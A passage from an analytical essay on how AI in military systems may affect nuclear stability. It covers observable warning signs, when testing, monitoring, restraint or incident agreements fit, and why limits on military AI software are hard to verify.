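A yearly review is enough for most of the table. Some events should prompt one immediately.

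| Observable sign | What it might mean | Grade to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines stay closer to home, or more go to sea | Their owner doubts that they can hide | Finding submarines |
| A government moves to launch on warning | It fears losing its forces before it can respond | Launcher search, warning software |
| Launchers leave garrison more often, or new tunnels and decoys appear | Fear of surveillance or of hidden drones | Launcher search, drone attacks |
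| Leaders let more officers order a launch | Fear of an attack on the leadership | Fast conventional targeting |
| Warning centres cut their staff | Software has taken over part of the judgement | Judging an attack |
| Large orders for radar satellites or interceptors | Hardware is getting cheaper | Launcher search, missile defence |
| A new way to detect deep submarines works in rough seas | A physical limit has gone | Finding submarines |

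Davis considers launch on warning a possible response if submarines become trackable, and Horowitz says that trusting warning algorithms too much could lead to staff cuts. Both signs matter because a government would be acting on its fear for its submarines or its confidence in the algorithms, whatever it said in public.

Each sign also has innocent explanations. A navy may keep submarines in port because it is short of parts. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that South has lost confidence in its submarines, and that a change in patrols is twice as likely if it has as if it has not. Seeing the change raises the chance to only 18 per cent. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 31 per cent, which justifies a new assessment but not a new policy.

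### What each class calls for

Testing is the main way to reduce the danger from uses that are already in service and are dangerous because they make mistakes, such as target recognition and planning aids. CNAS suggests that governments publish how they test military AI, without revealing the results for particular systems, and promote common standards. But a rival who learns to test better will also field better weapons. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends partly on whether the rival's improvement makes the sharer safer. North is safer if South's missile warning gives fewer false alarms, but not if South gets better at finding North's launchers. North could therefore share its methods for testing missile warning and keep its other testing methods secret.

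Monitoring is appropriate for uses that physics or hardware still limits, including submarine detection and orbital interceptors. A government can watch for the signs above and spend modestly on countermeasures in the meantime.

For uses close to a nuclear decision, the best answer is restraint, which a government can exercise alone. CNAS points out that a government that wants people to control its launches for its own reasons need not first verify that others do the same. Restraint can also mean protecting time for deliberation. Three days into the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except direct military action. Ten days later, diplomacy had ended the crisis. Davis tells this story as a warning about AI that speeds up decisions. A government could respond by barring software from shortening the time it sets aside for leaders to think.

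Agreements, such as the incidents agreement Horowitz proposes, make most sense where machines from both sides meet. An earlier version from CNAS includes notice of deployments in disputed areas, a hotline, and rules of behaviour, such as never firing first. Its great advantage is that other countries can see how a drone behaves even though they can't see its code.

CNAS also discusses markings that would show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas closed to autonomous systems. Both ideas are weaker, because a government can paint a false marking, and closed areas would help most where countries dispute who owns the territory. Even good rules of behaviour may fail if obeying them is dangerous. In the First World War, submarines had to surface and expose themselves to attack to follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

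Such agreements have had modest success. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and that a new one would work best in peacetime. American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued to meet dangerously despite agreements in 1998 and 2014. An incidents agreement is still worth having because it has few drawbacks, but it would do nothing about launcher searches or warning software.

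Limits on what the software can do are much harder to verify. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin writes that satellites could watch missile silos and submarines being built, whereas AI is developed indoors and mostly for civilian purposes. He concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, or for any other military purpose, would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

Fujimoto and Benz illustrate the difficulty of verifying limits on military AI with a 1987 treaty, under which inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. The inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads, and both sides could accept a physical measurement. No equivalent measurement shows what an AI model will do in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz want research into monitoring the computing power behind military AI, which might work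 if computing power correlates closely enough with danger. They present that correlation as a hypothesis. They also acknowledge a discouraging precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of talks, partly because the same research serves civilian and military purposes.

Lin's conclusion is convincing for code but too broad if it discourages limits on everything around the code. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which compared 31 arms control agreements, describes verification as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as how much inspectors may see and whether they can visit without a special request. A treaty could count some of the limiting factors in the summary table, such as interceptors for missile defence and radar satellites for the launcher search, because they are physical objects. Nothing comparable limits a language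 model that advises a leader, so self-restraint is the only realistic protection there.

Being able to count hardware isn't enough to limit it if states have no political interest in doing so. Verification can't create a shared interest in restraint, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. That same month, only 40 states endorsed the final document of an international summit on military AI, compared with more than 60 at the previous one. Neither China nor the United States endorsed it, according to RSIS (2026). *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that tension between Washington and its European allies made some governments hesitate to sign.

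CNAS (2022) notes that arms control has always been the exception, but that states sometimes restrain themselves without any explicit agreement. For example, North could decide not to station short-flight missiles within reach of South's launcher garrisons, and South could check this with its own satellites, without access to North's code.
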